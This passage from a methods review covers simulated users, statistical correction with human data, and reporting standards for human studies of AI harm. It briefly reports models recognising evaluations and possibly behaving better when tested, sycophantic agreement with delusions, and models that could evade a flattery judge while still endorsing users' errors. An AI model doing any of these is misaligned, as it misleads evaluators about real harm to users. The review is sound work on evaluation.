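Models with greater general ability were not reliably better simulators. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, a model's rank on Chatbot Arena, which is based on people's votes, did not reliably predict its index. For instance, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0. One likely reason is that companies train models to be thorough, courteous assistants, which makes them unlike many customers.

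The gap could be wider with real customers. The human participants were acting out a task for pay and had no flight or refund at stake, so they had less reason to get angry or give up.

### Precision and recall of user behaviour

A simulator can write convincing messages and still represent only one kind of user. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the range of behaviour among simulated and real users, using precision and recall. Precision is high when the simulator's behaviour is common among real users, and recall is high when the simulator covers the behaviour that real users show.

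Suppose half of real users write terse commands and half write detailed requests. A simulator that writes only detailed requests has high precision but low recall, because it misses half the users. One that writes both kinds, but often adds effusive thanks that no real user would write, has good recall but lower precision.

Mehri and colleagues took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing from WildChat, a public collection. A model summarised what each user wanted, and 24 simulators pursued the same goals in new conversations. Another model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests and responded to answers. Software sorted these descriptions into 500 groups, and the researchers compared how real and simulated users were distributed across the groups. A value of zero in the table would mean that the two distributions were identical.

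| Compared with real users | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 0.247 | 0.531 |
| UserLM-8B | 0.349 | 0.411 |

Even the best simulators differed from real users much more than real users differed from one another. Most had about as much trouble with precision as with recall. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro often reproduced the way users reject a solution or ask for an alternative, but it missed many terse, businesslike exchanges and added too many greetings, thanks and farewells.

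Part of the gap may arise because the simulated users talked to a newer assistant than the WildChat users did, and people may behave differently when the answers are better. The comparison between real users doesn't include this difference in assistants.

HumanLM-opinion almost matched the best simulator on coding, but had an index of only 46.9 in the customer-service study. A simulator that is realistic for one task may therefore not be realistic for another. UserLM-8B did best on writing, though its developers had trained it on WildChat conversations that overlap with the test.

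Using several simulators helps only a little. Choosing at random between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 for each coding conversation reduced the distance from 0.246 to 0.226. Many simulators also behaved similarly, so the same result from three simulators is weaker evidence than the same result from three different groups of people.

### Changing the prompt or the weights

The obvious remedy is to tell the simulator to write more like a person. *AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) tested this for conversational search, in which people look for information by chatting. Its simulated users wrote an average of 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. The real users' messages came from the organisers of a research collection, so they only approximate what the public would write.

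The researchers trained a classifier to distinguish real messages from simulated ones. It achieved an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.88, which means that if one message of each kind is picked at random, there is an 88% chance that the classifier rates the simulated one as more likely to be simulated. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1.

Zerhoudi and colleagues tried asking for short messages, showing the model real examples and having software revise the prompt repeatedly. The examples reduced the average message length to 12.3 words, but a classifier still reached an AUC of 0.94. No prompt brought the AUC below about 0.84. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings, but it also failed to help. GPT-5-mini's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a sample of 50 tasks.

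Changing the model's weights worked much better. The researchers trained a small open model on real messages, then on the messages it generated that the classifier scored as most human. The AUC fell to 0.45, about what guessing would give.

Three people also read pairs of conversations and tried to pick out the simulated one. They were right in 28 to 30 of 30 trials with the original simulator, but in only 4 to 11 with the trained one. Guessing would give about 15 correct answers, and a score of 4 is very unlikely by chance, so at least one person seems to have noticed a difference and taken the simulated user for the real one. This conflicts with Zerhoudi and colleagues' conclusion that people could not tell the trained simulator from a real user.

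The added realism changed the evaluation's results. In one collection, real users' queries found nothing relevant on 86% of turns. On those turns, the original simulator's queries found something relevant 57% of the time and the trained simulator's 14% of the time. An evaluator using the original simulator would have missed many of the search system's failures. Asking for short messages removed only about a third of the overestimate of search quality. In an easier collection, none of the simulators had a detectable bias.

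This remedy requires conversations from the kind of people the simulator is meant to imitate. A team studying people in a mental health crisis may have few usable conversations, and HumanLM-opinion's poor index suggests that training on other users may not be enough.

### A simulated test that people confirmed

Ibrahim and colleagues checked their simulated test against people's reactions. They instructed one version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to behave in human-like ways often and another to do so as little as possible, and used the simulated test to confirm that the two versions differed. Then 1,101 people each talked to one version for 10 to 20 minutes. On a five-point scale of how human the chatbot seemed, the more human-like version averaged 4 and the other 3.25. People also described the more human-like version in slightly more human terms.

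At $20 an hour, participants' pay would have totalled about $5,500 if sessions averaged 15 minutes. The researchers paid participants once and can now run the automated test on any number of chatbots. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances in the test came after the opening turn, so a single question would have missed them.

This is good evidence that people notice the behaviours the test counts. It is weaker evidence about the simulated user, because the two versions were deliberately very different. The four commercial chatbots Ibrahim and colleagues tested had similar profiles, and the study doesn't show whether people would notice the smaller differences between them. A more direct check would have the same judges label the participants' own conversations to see whether real users bring out each behaviour as often as simulated ones.

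Crowdworkers rated the simulated user as more human-like than the chatbots, at 4.46 out of 5 compared with 3.47. But a simulator can seem human to readers without behaving as real users do, as the search study shows. A more reassuring result is that changing the simulator's model or persona altered how often each behaviour appeared but not which categories were most common.

The test also had an advantage that many safety studies lack. It measured what the chatbot wrote, so the simulated user only had to keep the conversation going. In a study of whether people follow bad advice, the simulated user's decision is the result, so any lack of realism affects it directly.

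### Finding failures, ranking models and estimating harm

Simulated users need the least realism when they are used to find failures. If a chatbot encourages someone's belief in telepathy with a pet, anyone can see the problem in the transcript, even though a model wrote the user's messages. The evidence supports this use well, provided that someone checks that the conversation is plausible and that the judge has assessed it correctly.

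A test that finds no failures is much less informative. Many real patients in the medical trial left out symptoms, and a simulator that lists every symptom at once can't show whether a chatbot would ask about the missing ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that the two exposed different patterns of failure. A model may also recognise that it is being tested, and might then behave better than it would with a real user. Gupta and colleagues repeatedly saw Grok 4 and three Claude models recognise the test.

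An unrealistic simulator can still rank models correctly if its errors affect every model equally, but they may not. If the simulated user has already supplied every detail, a chatbot that asks good follow-up questions gains little from this skill, so the test could rank it too low.

The search study seems to support using simulated users to rank systems, since its automated scores put 12 search systems in nearly the same order as human relevance judgements did. The two rankings agreed on 83% to 95% of pairs of systems, depending on the collection. But this agreement came from the model that judged the search results and hardly depended on how realistic the simulated user was. In one collection, the agreement on the order of the six closest systems could have been due to chance.

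Bloom's rankings were also less stable than Anthropic's announcement suggests. Anthropic ranked four Claude models by how much they favoured their own work, and said the rankings remained "largely consistent" when the settings changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed the least biased, but Gupta and colleagues report that the other three changed places considerably depending on how long the evaluating model reasoned. Simulation is therefore reasonable for finding large differences between models, but not for ranking models that perform similarly. Zhou and colleagues recommend having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, then reporting whether the ranking holds.

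The evidence doesn't support using simulated users alone to estimate how often harm occurs. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested simulators on a decision closely related to safety, which 50 people had made in an earlier study. After seeing the start of an AI's answer, each person chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The best simulator's reliance rates were wrong by 22.5 percentage points on average.

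It also failed to predict how reliance varied between subjects such as law and mathematics. Its estimates of these differences were wrong by 8.3 points on average, while assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the study with new people would give an error of about 3.5. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters against a single human study, so newer models might do better. But the simulated patients in the trial by Bean and colleagues also predicted people's decisions poorly.

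The direction of these errors varies, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct them. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users made the agent look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on the hardest ones. The agent's success rate also varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users represented speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English worst, so an estimate could be roughly right overall but wrong for the people most at risk.

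Bloom also writes its scenarios specifically to bring out the behaviour being tested, so a rate of 88% for delusional sycophancy applies only to those scenarios. To estimate how many people a chatbot harms in this way, a team would also need to know how often users express delusional beliefs, how they phrase them and what they do after reading the reply. Chat logs could help with the first two, but only a study of users could establish the third.

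## Combining a few human results with many automated ones

Simulated users predict people's decisions too poorly to replace human participants, but their results can still make a small human study more precise. A team runs the automated test on a very large number of cases and the human study on a small number, then uses the human results to correct the automated ones. Statisticians have long used this technique, called "control variates", and survey researchers have a close equivalent. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general version that gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about the AI system that makes the predictions.

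### How the correction works

Suppose a team wants to know how often people make a safe decision after consulting a chatbot. It gives 200 people a scenario each. A simulated user then works through the same 200 scenarios and 20,000 others. The team combines the results as follows, where w is a weight:

estimate = human mean + w × (automated mean on the large sample − automated mean on the human sample)

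In an invented example, 60% of the people decide safely. The simulated user decides safely in 80% of the same 200 scenarios and in 76% of the 20,000 others. With a weight of 0.5, the estimate is 60 + 0.5 × (76 − 80), or 58%. The team lowers its estimate because the simulated user did slightly better on the 200 scenarios than on the rest, which suggests that those scenarios were a little easier than average.

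The simulated user is far too successful, but this does not bias the estimate, because the excess appears in both automated means and cancels when the team subtracts one from the other. If both sets of scenarios are random samples from the same collection, the difference between the two automated means averages zero over repeated studies. Adding a fixed multiple of that difference to the human mean therefore keeps the estimate correct on average, however poor the simulator is.

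A poor simulator can still add noise, which is why the weight matters. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method, which in effect sets the weight to 1, can give wider intervals than the human data alone when predictions are inaccurate. If human and automated results have the same spread and a correlation of 0.3, a weight of 1 makes 200 people worth only about 143. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the best weight, which in the notation used here is:

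w = r × (spread of human results ÷ spread of automated results) × N ÷ (N + n)

Here r is the correlation between human and automated results, n is the number of people and N is the number of extra automated cases. If the simulator's results are unrelated to people's, the best weight is zero and the team reports the human mean. A negative correlation is as useful as a positive one, because the weight becomes negative too.

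In practice, a team has to estimate the weight from its human data. This introduces a small bias, which shrinks quickly as the sample grows. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, however, the standard significance test produced too many false positives when the human sample was small. They found a permutation test more reliable, though it assumes the data are symmetric.

### How much a simulator can save

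With the best weight, the correction multiplies the variance of the human mean by:

1 − r² × N ÷ (N + n)

When N is very large, this is close to 1 − r², so a sample of n people is equivalent to one of n ÷ (1 − r²) people. The table shows the equivalent sample size for 200 people.

| Correlation | 200 extra automated cases | 1,000 extra cases | Very many extra cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 209 | 216 | 220 |
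| 0.5 | 229 | 253 | 267 |
| 0.8 | 294 | 429 | 556 |
| 0.9 | 336 | 615 | 1,053 |

If simulated and human results have a correlation of 0.3, even millions of simulated conversations add no more precision than about 20 extra participants would. At the rate Bean and colleagues paid in their medical trial, those 20 participants would cost £45, much less than building a simulator. A weakly correlated simulator therefore saves little unless participants are very expensive.

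High correlations are hard to reach because people given the same scenario make different decisions. In the earlier invented example about variance, differences between scenarios accounted for 0.02 of a total variance of 0.21. Even if a simulator predicted perfectly how hard each scenario was, its correlation with individual decisions would be only 0.31. If 200 people each had a different scenario, adding the simulator's results would make the estimate about as precise as one from 221 people alone.

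The gain can be much larger when many people share a few scenarios. In the same example, a study with 100 people and ten scenarios had a standard error of 0.062. Running the perfect simulator on thousands more scenarios would remove the scenario variance and reduce the standard error to 0.044, slightly lower than the study could reach by adding any number of people to the original ten scenarios. Automated runs are therefore most useful for covering more scenarios. But no simulator is perfect, and ten scenarios are too few to estimate the weight reliably. The correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.7 in the medical trial were between averages for ten scenarios, so using them in the formula for individual people would exaggerate the gain.

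### Savings in practice

In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied control variates to human ratings of summaries and answers to questions. They combined the ratings with automatic scores, such as how many words a summary shared with one written by a person. This reduced the number of ratings needed by only 7% to 13%.

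Both the automatic scores and the raters limited how far the number of ratings could be reduced. On most of the questions, disagreement between raters was about as large as the variation in quality they were measuring. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that a perfect automatic score would have cut the number of ratings by 58% to 86%, and that perfectly consistent raters would have cut it by 30% to 41%. Asking workers to correct a summary instead of rating it made their judgements more consistent, but raised the price from about $0.15 to $0.40 per summary. By their formula, the greater consistency would reduce the number of judgements by about a third, which is too little to offset the higher price.

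Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, used the method to compare language models. People and an automated judge each chose the better of two replies. The table shows the average reduction in human votes needed for the same precision on two public collections.

| Automated judge | Chatbot Arena | MT Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
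| Skywork-8B, a small open model | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B after training on human votes | 24.8% | 12.6% |

The best result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. The researchers excluded votes on the model under test when they trained the judge, so the improvement carried over to models the judge had not seen. The method still needed some human votes on each new model to correct the judge's errors.

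Zhou, Song and Zanette suggest that a team can predict the saving from a small sample before paying for a full study, but the prediction will be rough. If 100 votes give a correlation of 0.35, the 95% interval is about 0.17 to 0.51, so the saving could be from 3% to 26%.

The correction's main benefit may be accurate error margins. Gao and colleagues tested it on machine translation, using large collections of human ratings to establish the true differences between systems. The 95% intervals based only on scores from one automated judge contained the true difference about 30% of the time. After correction with human ratings, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

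They also found that the design of a comparison can matter more than the automated score. Scoring two systems on different texts instead of the same ones increased the variance by 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset, even with the correction.

Savings have also been small in surveys. In *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, Wei and Zhu (2026) predicted 83 outcomes from two large US surveys, one mainly of opinions and one of health. Their large sample came from the American Community Survey, which records people's circumstances but does not ask about those outcomes. When estimating averages, using models trained on survey answers was equivalent to surveying about 7% to 12% more people. Language models asked to answer as respondents gave smaller gains.

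Better models might not help much if people's lives are hard to predict. Wei and Zhu cite a contest in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about children's earlier lives to predict how they were doing at 15. The best model for the most predictable outcome explained about 23% of the variance. A predictor that good would make a survey as precise as one with 30% more people.

None of these applications measured harm to people using a chatbot, so the savings for such studies could be quite different.

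### When the correction is valid

The participants must be a random sample of the population the team wants to study, or the team must weight their answers to represent it. The automated cases must represent the same population. Otherwise, the correction may give a precise estimate for the wrong population. A trial of healthy online volunteers won't show how patients in a crisis behave, however many simulated patients the team adds.

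The team must also pair each participant's result with an automated result for the same scenario, preferably from a simulated user with similar characteristics. Without these pairs, it can't calculate the correlation or choose a weight.

*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds that the predictor must be independent of the data used to correct it. If a team tunes its simulated user on the answers of 200 participants and then corrects it with the same answers, its errors will look smaller than they are, because the simulator will fit those people better than anyone else. The team should therefore tune it on different people.

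Finally, each new model needs fresh human data, unless the team assumes that the link between human and automated results has not changed. Suppose simulated users overstated the rate of safe decisions by 20 percentage points with last year's chatbot but by only 10 with this year's. Subtracting last year's 20 points would make the new chatbot look 10 points less safe than it is, and running more simulated conversations would not reveal the mistake.

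New data can be hard to get when a study relies on specialists. *EuroExec* (2026), an evaluation of language models on executive decisions, notes that adding newer models becomes infeasible without repeating the whole study, because the organisers lose access to the experts who took part.

Teams can reuse some of what they learned from earlier models. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, show that averaging corrections from related tasks biases the results when the tasks differ. They instead learn the relationship between automated and human scores from the other tasks, then correct the result with human labels from the task being evaluated. This helps only if the relationship is curved, because choosing the best weight already makes any straight-line adjustment. For example, people might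 see no difference between replies that an automated judge scores 2 and 4, but a large difference between 7 and 9.

They tested this on language models' answers to questions about the 2024 US election. People rated how much an answer changed when the model knew something about the user's background or politics, and GPT-5 mini provided the automated ratings. Sharing information between tasks narrowed the confidence intervals substantially when human ratings were scarce. If the other tasks are misleading, the intervals become wider but remain valid.

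Past results can also help a team decide how to allocate its participants. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses earlier pairs of human and model answers to predict which questions in a new survey will need the most correction. The team can then assign more people to those questions without running a pilot, though it still needs human answers for the survey itself.

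### Testing for a behaviour instead of a harm

A team that cannot study people for every new model could first show by experiment that a particular behaviour harms users, then test later models only for that behaviour, using it as a validated proxy for the harm. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend starting with a chain of cause and effect. For example, training a model to please users might make it agree with their false beliefs, which might lead them to make worse decisions. To test the second link, researchers could randomly assign people to versions of a chatbot that agree more or less often, then compare the decisions people make. If people make worse decisions with the more agreeable version, an automated test can count how often later models agree with false beliefs.

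The experiment is essential because a behaviour can look harmful without having the expected effect. In Google DeepMind's political conversations, for example, a model told to manipulate people used more manipulative tactics but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims a model makes may be a better proxy for persuasiveness, since it was associated with larger changes of opinion in two sets of experiments.

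A validation study should also include several levels of the behaviour. A trial that compares a very flattering chatbot with a very blunt one can show that heavy flattery does harm, but not whether halving it would halve the harm.

Unlike the statistical correction, a proxy does not need new human data for every model. But its results are only as reliable as the assumption that the behaviour still has the same effect.

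### How a proxy stops working

A proxy can fail when developers train models to score well on it. Chaganty and colleagues describe a summarisation contest in which developers tuned their systems to ROUGE, a score based on word overlap with human summaries. Eventually, the systems' ROUGE scores were indistinguishable from those of human summaries, but human judges saw hardly any improvement. Better summaries had tended to share more words with human ones before the tuning, but developers then found ways to increase the overlap without improving the summaries.

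The same could happen with a safety test. If a developer penalises replies that a judge flags as flattery, the model may stop using obvious compliments but continue to endorse users' mistakes in more neutral language. Its score would improve while its effect on users stayed the same. This can happen even if nobody trains on the test, because repeatedly choosing the version with the best score also favours versions that exploit the test's weaknesses. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping some judges and scenarios out of training and model selection. They also need to repeat the human experiment after training against the behaviour, because only people's reactions can show whether the harm has fallen too.

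An automated proxy can stop predicting human results when users change, even if the model stays the same. People who have used chatbots for years may learn to ignore flattery, in which case the proxy would overstate the harm. METR notes that other companies may take months to build tools that make a model more useful, so the harm from a model that gives dangerous technical help could instead grow. Ibrahim and colleagues warn against assuming that all users are alike, since people differ in expertise and psychological state, and models adapt their replies to who the user appears to be. A proxy validated on healthy adults might therefore miss harm to lonely teenagers.

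Translating a proxy test into another language raises a similar problem. Dhar and colleagues report that agreement between automatic scores and human judgements can change with the language, subject, task and type of model, so a team should validate the test again for each important new use.

### Trials twice a year

In the post published by METR, a member of the Active Site trial's team proposes regular checks of this kind. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is too little time for a long trial. They would therefore continue to run benchmarks on every model. Separate randomised trials, "perhaps twice annually", would check whether the benchmarks were still a good guide to what people could do. Each trial could cover several models. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, the organisers could instead keep one trial running and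 recruit new participants as models came out.

Two trials a year would be only a weak check if they were as underpowered as Active Site's, because they could easily show no clear effect even if a benchmark had correctly indicated an increase in risk. Organisers would learn more by comparing benchmark scores with success on individual tasks and by looking for a pattern over several trials.

The proposal also depends on release decisions being reversible. If a trial finds that a model is more dangerous than its benchmark scores suggested, the company must be able to strengthen its safeguards. According to the post, a few months of higher risk are tolerable if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away. The proposal does not work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies.

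Even for a model that stays on the company's servers, the delay could be longer than six months. Suppose a company releases a model just after one trial has started. The next trial begins six months later and lasts two months. If publication then takes almost six months, as it did for Active Site, the public results will arrive about 14 months after the release. Sharing early results with the company would shorten the delay, but only if it had stronger safeguards ready. The post estimates that recent filters for chemical, biological and nuclear risks probably took months to develop, and urges companies to build such safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

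## Shared procedures for human studies

Researchers can check an earlier trial by repeating it only if they know how it was run, and published reports often leave this out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) lists nine public results on whether language models help people with harmful tasks. Four lack a sample size, and only one has open data. Two of the results concern drafting plans to acquire biological weapons. In Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, people with AI scored 2.1 times as high as people without it, a statistically significant difference. A later card gives a ratio of 1.5 for the same model, which was not significant. Without the sample sizes, readers can't tell whether the two results conflict or differ only by chance.

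Paskov and colleagues interviewed people about the problems with uplift studies and possible remedies. Most of the remedies remove one obstacle to repeating a study but leave others in place.

### Tasks, controls and users' skill

Some interviewees proposed that several organisations jointly fund a shared library of tasks. A second team could then use the original task instead of reconstructing it from a short description. Before a study began, its designers could ask specialists how well each task represents the real danger, and record what they would conclude from different results.

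Tasks in a shared library may still be flawed. If every team uses the same ten tasks, any error in them affects all the teams' results, as happened with the dilemmas in research on the risky shift. Developers may also train models on published tasks. Each team could instead draw tasks at random from a large, partly secret library, but such a library would cost more to build.

A convention for control conditions would specify which tools the comparison group may use in a common setting, such as academic research. This would prevent two teams from getting different results merely because only one let its control group read AI summaries in search results. But conventions go out of date as ordinary tools change, so a team that repeats a 2026 study in 2028 may need two control groups, one with the tools of 2026 and one with those of 2028.

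Measuring participants' skill with AI can explain why two careful studies disagree. Suppose a chatbot raises skilled users' success by 20 percentage points and other users' by five. A study in which a quarter of participants are skilled will find an average rise of about nine points, while one in which three-quarters are skilled will find about 16. If both teams report results by skill level, readers can see that the findings agree. This requires both teams to give the same skill test before random assignment. Some teams also train participants to use AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, warns that training only the participants in the AI group could also teach them some of the subject, and suggests training both groups.

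Interviewees proposed restricted laptops, blocked websites and separate schedules to keep the control group from using AI. They also suggested an "amnesty" after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty and the researchers can exclude their data. But excluding data can introduce bias. If the most determined members of the control group are the ones who cheat, removing them makes the control group look less capable and exaggerates the benefit of AI. A team should therefore also report the comparison with everyone included.

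### What only developers can provide

A research team can record its tasks, controls and participants, but it usually can't preserve the model. For most leading models, the weights, safety filters and system prompt are on the provider's servers. Researchers can request a named version, but only the provider can keep all of these components unchanged under that name or restore a version it has withdrawn.

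Paskov and colleagues describe three things providers could do: guarantee that a version will not change during a study, give identifiers to the whole configuration as well as the model, and let researchers use stored snapshots in a secure environment. The snapshots don't have to be public.

A guarantee of access to a model only for the length of a study would often expire before anyone could repeat the work. Bean and colleagues published their medical trial almost 16 months after they finished collecting data, so providers would have to keep the same models available for even longer for another team to test them. Providers have reasons to refuse, because this takes computing capacity and staff time, and an old snapshot may lack newer safeguards.

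Outsiders can partly check whether a model has changed by sending it the same prompts at intervals. Suppose it refuses 10% of 500 prompts. If the replies are independent, a comparison of two days would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals of about six percentage points. It would often miss smaller changes and couldn't show why the model had changed. A team can avoid this problem by keeping its own copy of a model with downloadable weights, but the results may not apply to the commercial chatbots most people use.

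Developers also control whether natural experiments are possible, in which researchers use differences in access that arise without a trial. Companies often release a product in stages because they can't serve everyone at once. If the order depends on something unrelated to the outcome, such as server capacity in each region, researchers can compare people who have access with people who are still waiting. The researchers don't need to recruit anyone, and people use the product in their ordinary surroundings.

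The comparison fails if the developer starts with paying subscribers, who may differ from everyone else. The results also arrive after the release has begun, which is too late if the developer can't withdraw the model. A second team can't repeat the same release, so it has to wait for another.

### Five documents for planning and reporting

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* grades a study's transparency on four levels. At the first level, researchers disclose whether they followed practices such as registering a plan in advance. At the second, they share their data, code and materials. At the third, an independent party confirms that the code produces the reported results and that the plan was registered before data collection.

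At the fourth level, independent teams test the finding itself. They can rerun the original analysis, try other reasonable analyses of the same data, or run a new study with new participants. The guidelines treat these as separate tests because passing one is little evidence of passing the others. Most of the social and behavioural science reanalyses they cite didn't closely match the original numbers, but 74% of the reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion.

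STREAM has 28 criteria for benchmarks, each with a minimum requirement and a fuller one. For instance, a developer should state which version of the model it tested, which safeguards were active, what results would have changed its conclusion, and how long it had to consider the results before release. For human uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues give only provisional advice, based on interviews with people who had run such studies.

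The Human Evaluation Datasheet, by Anastasia Shimorina and Anya Belz, is a form for studies in which people rate generated text. Researchers complete one for each experiment, describing the outputs, raters, criteria and design. NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual* covers whole applications and outlines the components of an evaluation like its ARIA pilot. The fifth document, the framework by Vaccaro and colleagues, concerns harmful uplift.

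| Document | Designed for | Main content | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial guidelines | Randomised trials of AI | 33 guidelines on design, analysis and reporting | No pilot or validation yet |
| STREAM | Chemical and biological benchmarks | 28 reporting criteria, plus provisional advice on uplift studies | Advice from 23 experts; worked examples |
| Human Evaluation Datasheet | Human ratings of text | A form for each experiment | Use in ReproHum's repeat studies |
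| ARIA planning manual | AI applications | Components of an ARIA-style evaluation | An earlier pilot of the approach with seven applications |
| Uplift framework | Harmful tasks | Three conditions, a ratio and a standard for statistical power | Anthropic's use of the ratio |

The datasheet has the clearest record of helping teams repeat studies, though those studies covered language tasks rather than harm. The trial guidelines state that they need expert review and pilot testing before anyone relies on them to design studies or set policy. They also reject a lighter version for small teams, on the grounds that strength in one area can't make up for a gap in another. That is true of a study's conclusions but less true of its records, because a team that can't afford a large sample can still report the model version and the time limit.

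Planning guides help at an earlier stage. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, for example, has evaluators define success in terms of specific measures and their uncertainty, then justify their choice of method.

### Two rules for different mistakes

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that an uplift study compare people working without AI, AI working alone, and people working with AI. The condition with AI alone shows whether users lose some of what the model knows, as they did in the medical trial. The main result is a ratio:

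uplift = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

A ratio of 1 means that AI made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues consider a missed danger worse than a false alarm, so they ask for at least 95% power, at the usual 5% significance level, to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. The trial guidelines, with their 0.5% threshold, put more weight on avoiding false alarms.

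The table shows how many people each group would need if 6.6% succeeded without AI, as in the Active Site trial. It uses the same rough approximation as before.

| Significance level and power | To detect a fivefold increase | To detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 80% (common practice) | 32 | 318 |
| 5% and 95% (uplift framework) | 53 | 526 |
| 0.5% and 80% (trial guidelines) | 54 | 539 |
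| 0.5% and 95% (both rules) | 80 | 802 |

The two rules require similar resources, and following both is practical if only a fivefold increase matters. The choice of threshold makes far more difference than the choice of rule. The Active Site trial, for example, ruled out a fivefold increase for its novices, models and tasks, but not a doubling. Unless a company and a regulator agree on a threshold beforehand, one could read the same result as reassuring and the other as inconclusive.

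The ratio is unreliable when success is rare. If nobody in the control group succeeds but someone with AI does, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that AI has given people a new capability. In a small study, this can easily happen by chance. With ten people in each group and a true success rate of 6.6% in both, a useless AI system would produce an infinite ratio about a quarter of the time. The ratio also has a ceiling when success is common. If 60% of people succeed without AI, it can't exceed 1.67. Teams should therefore report each group's success rate alongside the ratio.

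The framework also includes a way to check whether a safe task can stand in for a dangerous one. Specialists rate both tasks on features such as complexity and the knowledge required, and a formula turns the ratings into a similarity score. Researchers then test whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks.

The main text and the appendix set different standards for a good prediction. The main text suggests that the safe task should explain more than 25% of the variance, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.5. In the appendix, a correlation of 0.25 is enough, although it explains only about 6% of the variance. The appendix's procedure also requires measuring uplift on the target task, which researchers can't do when the target is making a weapon. They would have to validate the method on pairs of harmless tasks and assume that it extends to dangerous ones.

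### A fictional trial on a minimum reporting list

Suppose a team in Leeds tests whether a chatbot helps people avoid taking too much paracetamol, which many cold medicines contain. Participants see photographs of several packets and plan what they would take over 24 hours. Half use the chatbot and the rest use their normal sources. The list below draws on STREAM's provisional advice, the trial guidelines and the remedies from RAND's interviews. All the details are invented.

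| What to report | The team's entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | A plan to take more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours, calculated by software |
| Task | Six packets, 20 scenarios with one per person, a 15-minute limit, and a check by two pharmacists |
| Participants | 600 adults from an online platform, with their ages and education; no health workers |
| Model | Exact version, system prompt, filters, search setting, interface and dates |
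| Control condition | Any usual source except a chatbot; 40% read an AI summary in search results |
| Skill and training | A short test before random assignment; the same tutorial for both groups |
| Breaches and dropouts | Nine people in the control group admitted using a chatbot; 22 others left early |
| Analysis | A plan registered before recruitment; everyone counted in their original group |
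| Result | 18% made an unsafe plan without the chatbot and 12% with it, a difference of 6 points (95% interval 0.3 to 11.7) |
| Files | Public scenarios, code and anonymised data; transcripts on request |

The trial guidelines include a template for wording claims, which covers the population, the kind of AI access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. Here, the team could say that for adults in Leeds in May 2026, access to this version of the chatbot reduced unsafe plans by an estimated six points compared with their usual sources. It couldn't say that the chatbot prevents overdoses, because nobody took any medicine. It also couldn't call the evidence strong, because the p-value of about 0.04 doesn't meet the guidelines' stricter threshold.

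A second team in Leeds could follow nearly every entry. If the provider had withdrawn the model, the team could use a newer one, but the change of model might then explain a different result. Recruiting similar people and using the public scenarios would at least rule out some other explanations.

Complete reporting also wouldn't make a second trial likely to find the same result. If the true difference were six points, a second trial of the same size would find a significant difference only about 54% of the time. The true difference could be smaller, because replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals, according to the trial guidelines. If it were three points, the chance would be about 17%. The second team should therefore recruit more people and compare the two estimates, instead of checking only whether both are significant.

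### Legal duties to evaluate and report

Reporting rules matter more when the law requires companies to publish their tests. According to Paskov and colleagues, the EU AI Act mandates evaluations of frontier models, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require public reporting of safety evaluations. McCaslin and colleagues write that tests for dangerous capabilities are also a key part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

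Requiring evaluation or reporting doesn't necessarily produce studies that others can repeat. The results Vaccaro and colleagues collected were public, but many lacked basic details. A regulator that wanted repeatable human studies could ask for the items on a minimum list and have an independent body check them. This would roughly match the third level in the trial guidelines, which are presented as a starting point for standards.

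### Local context

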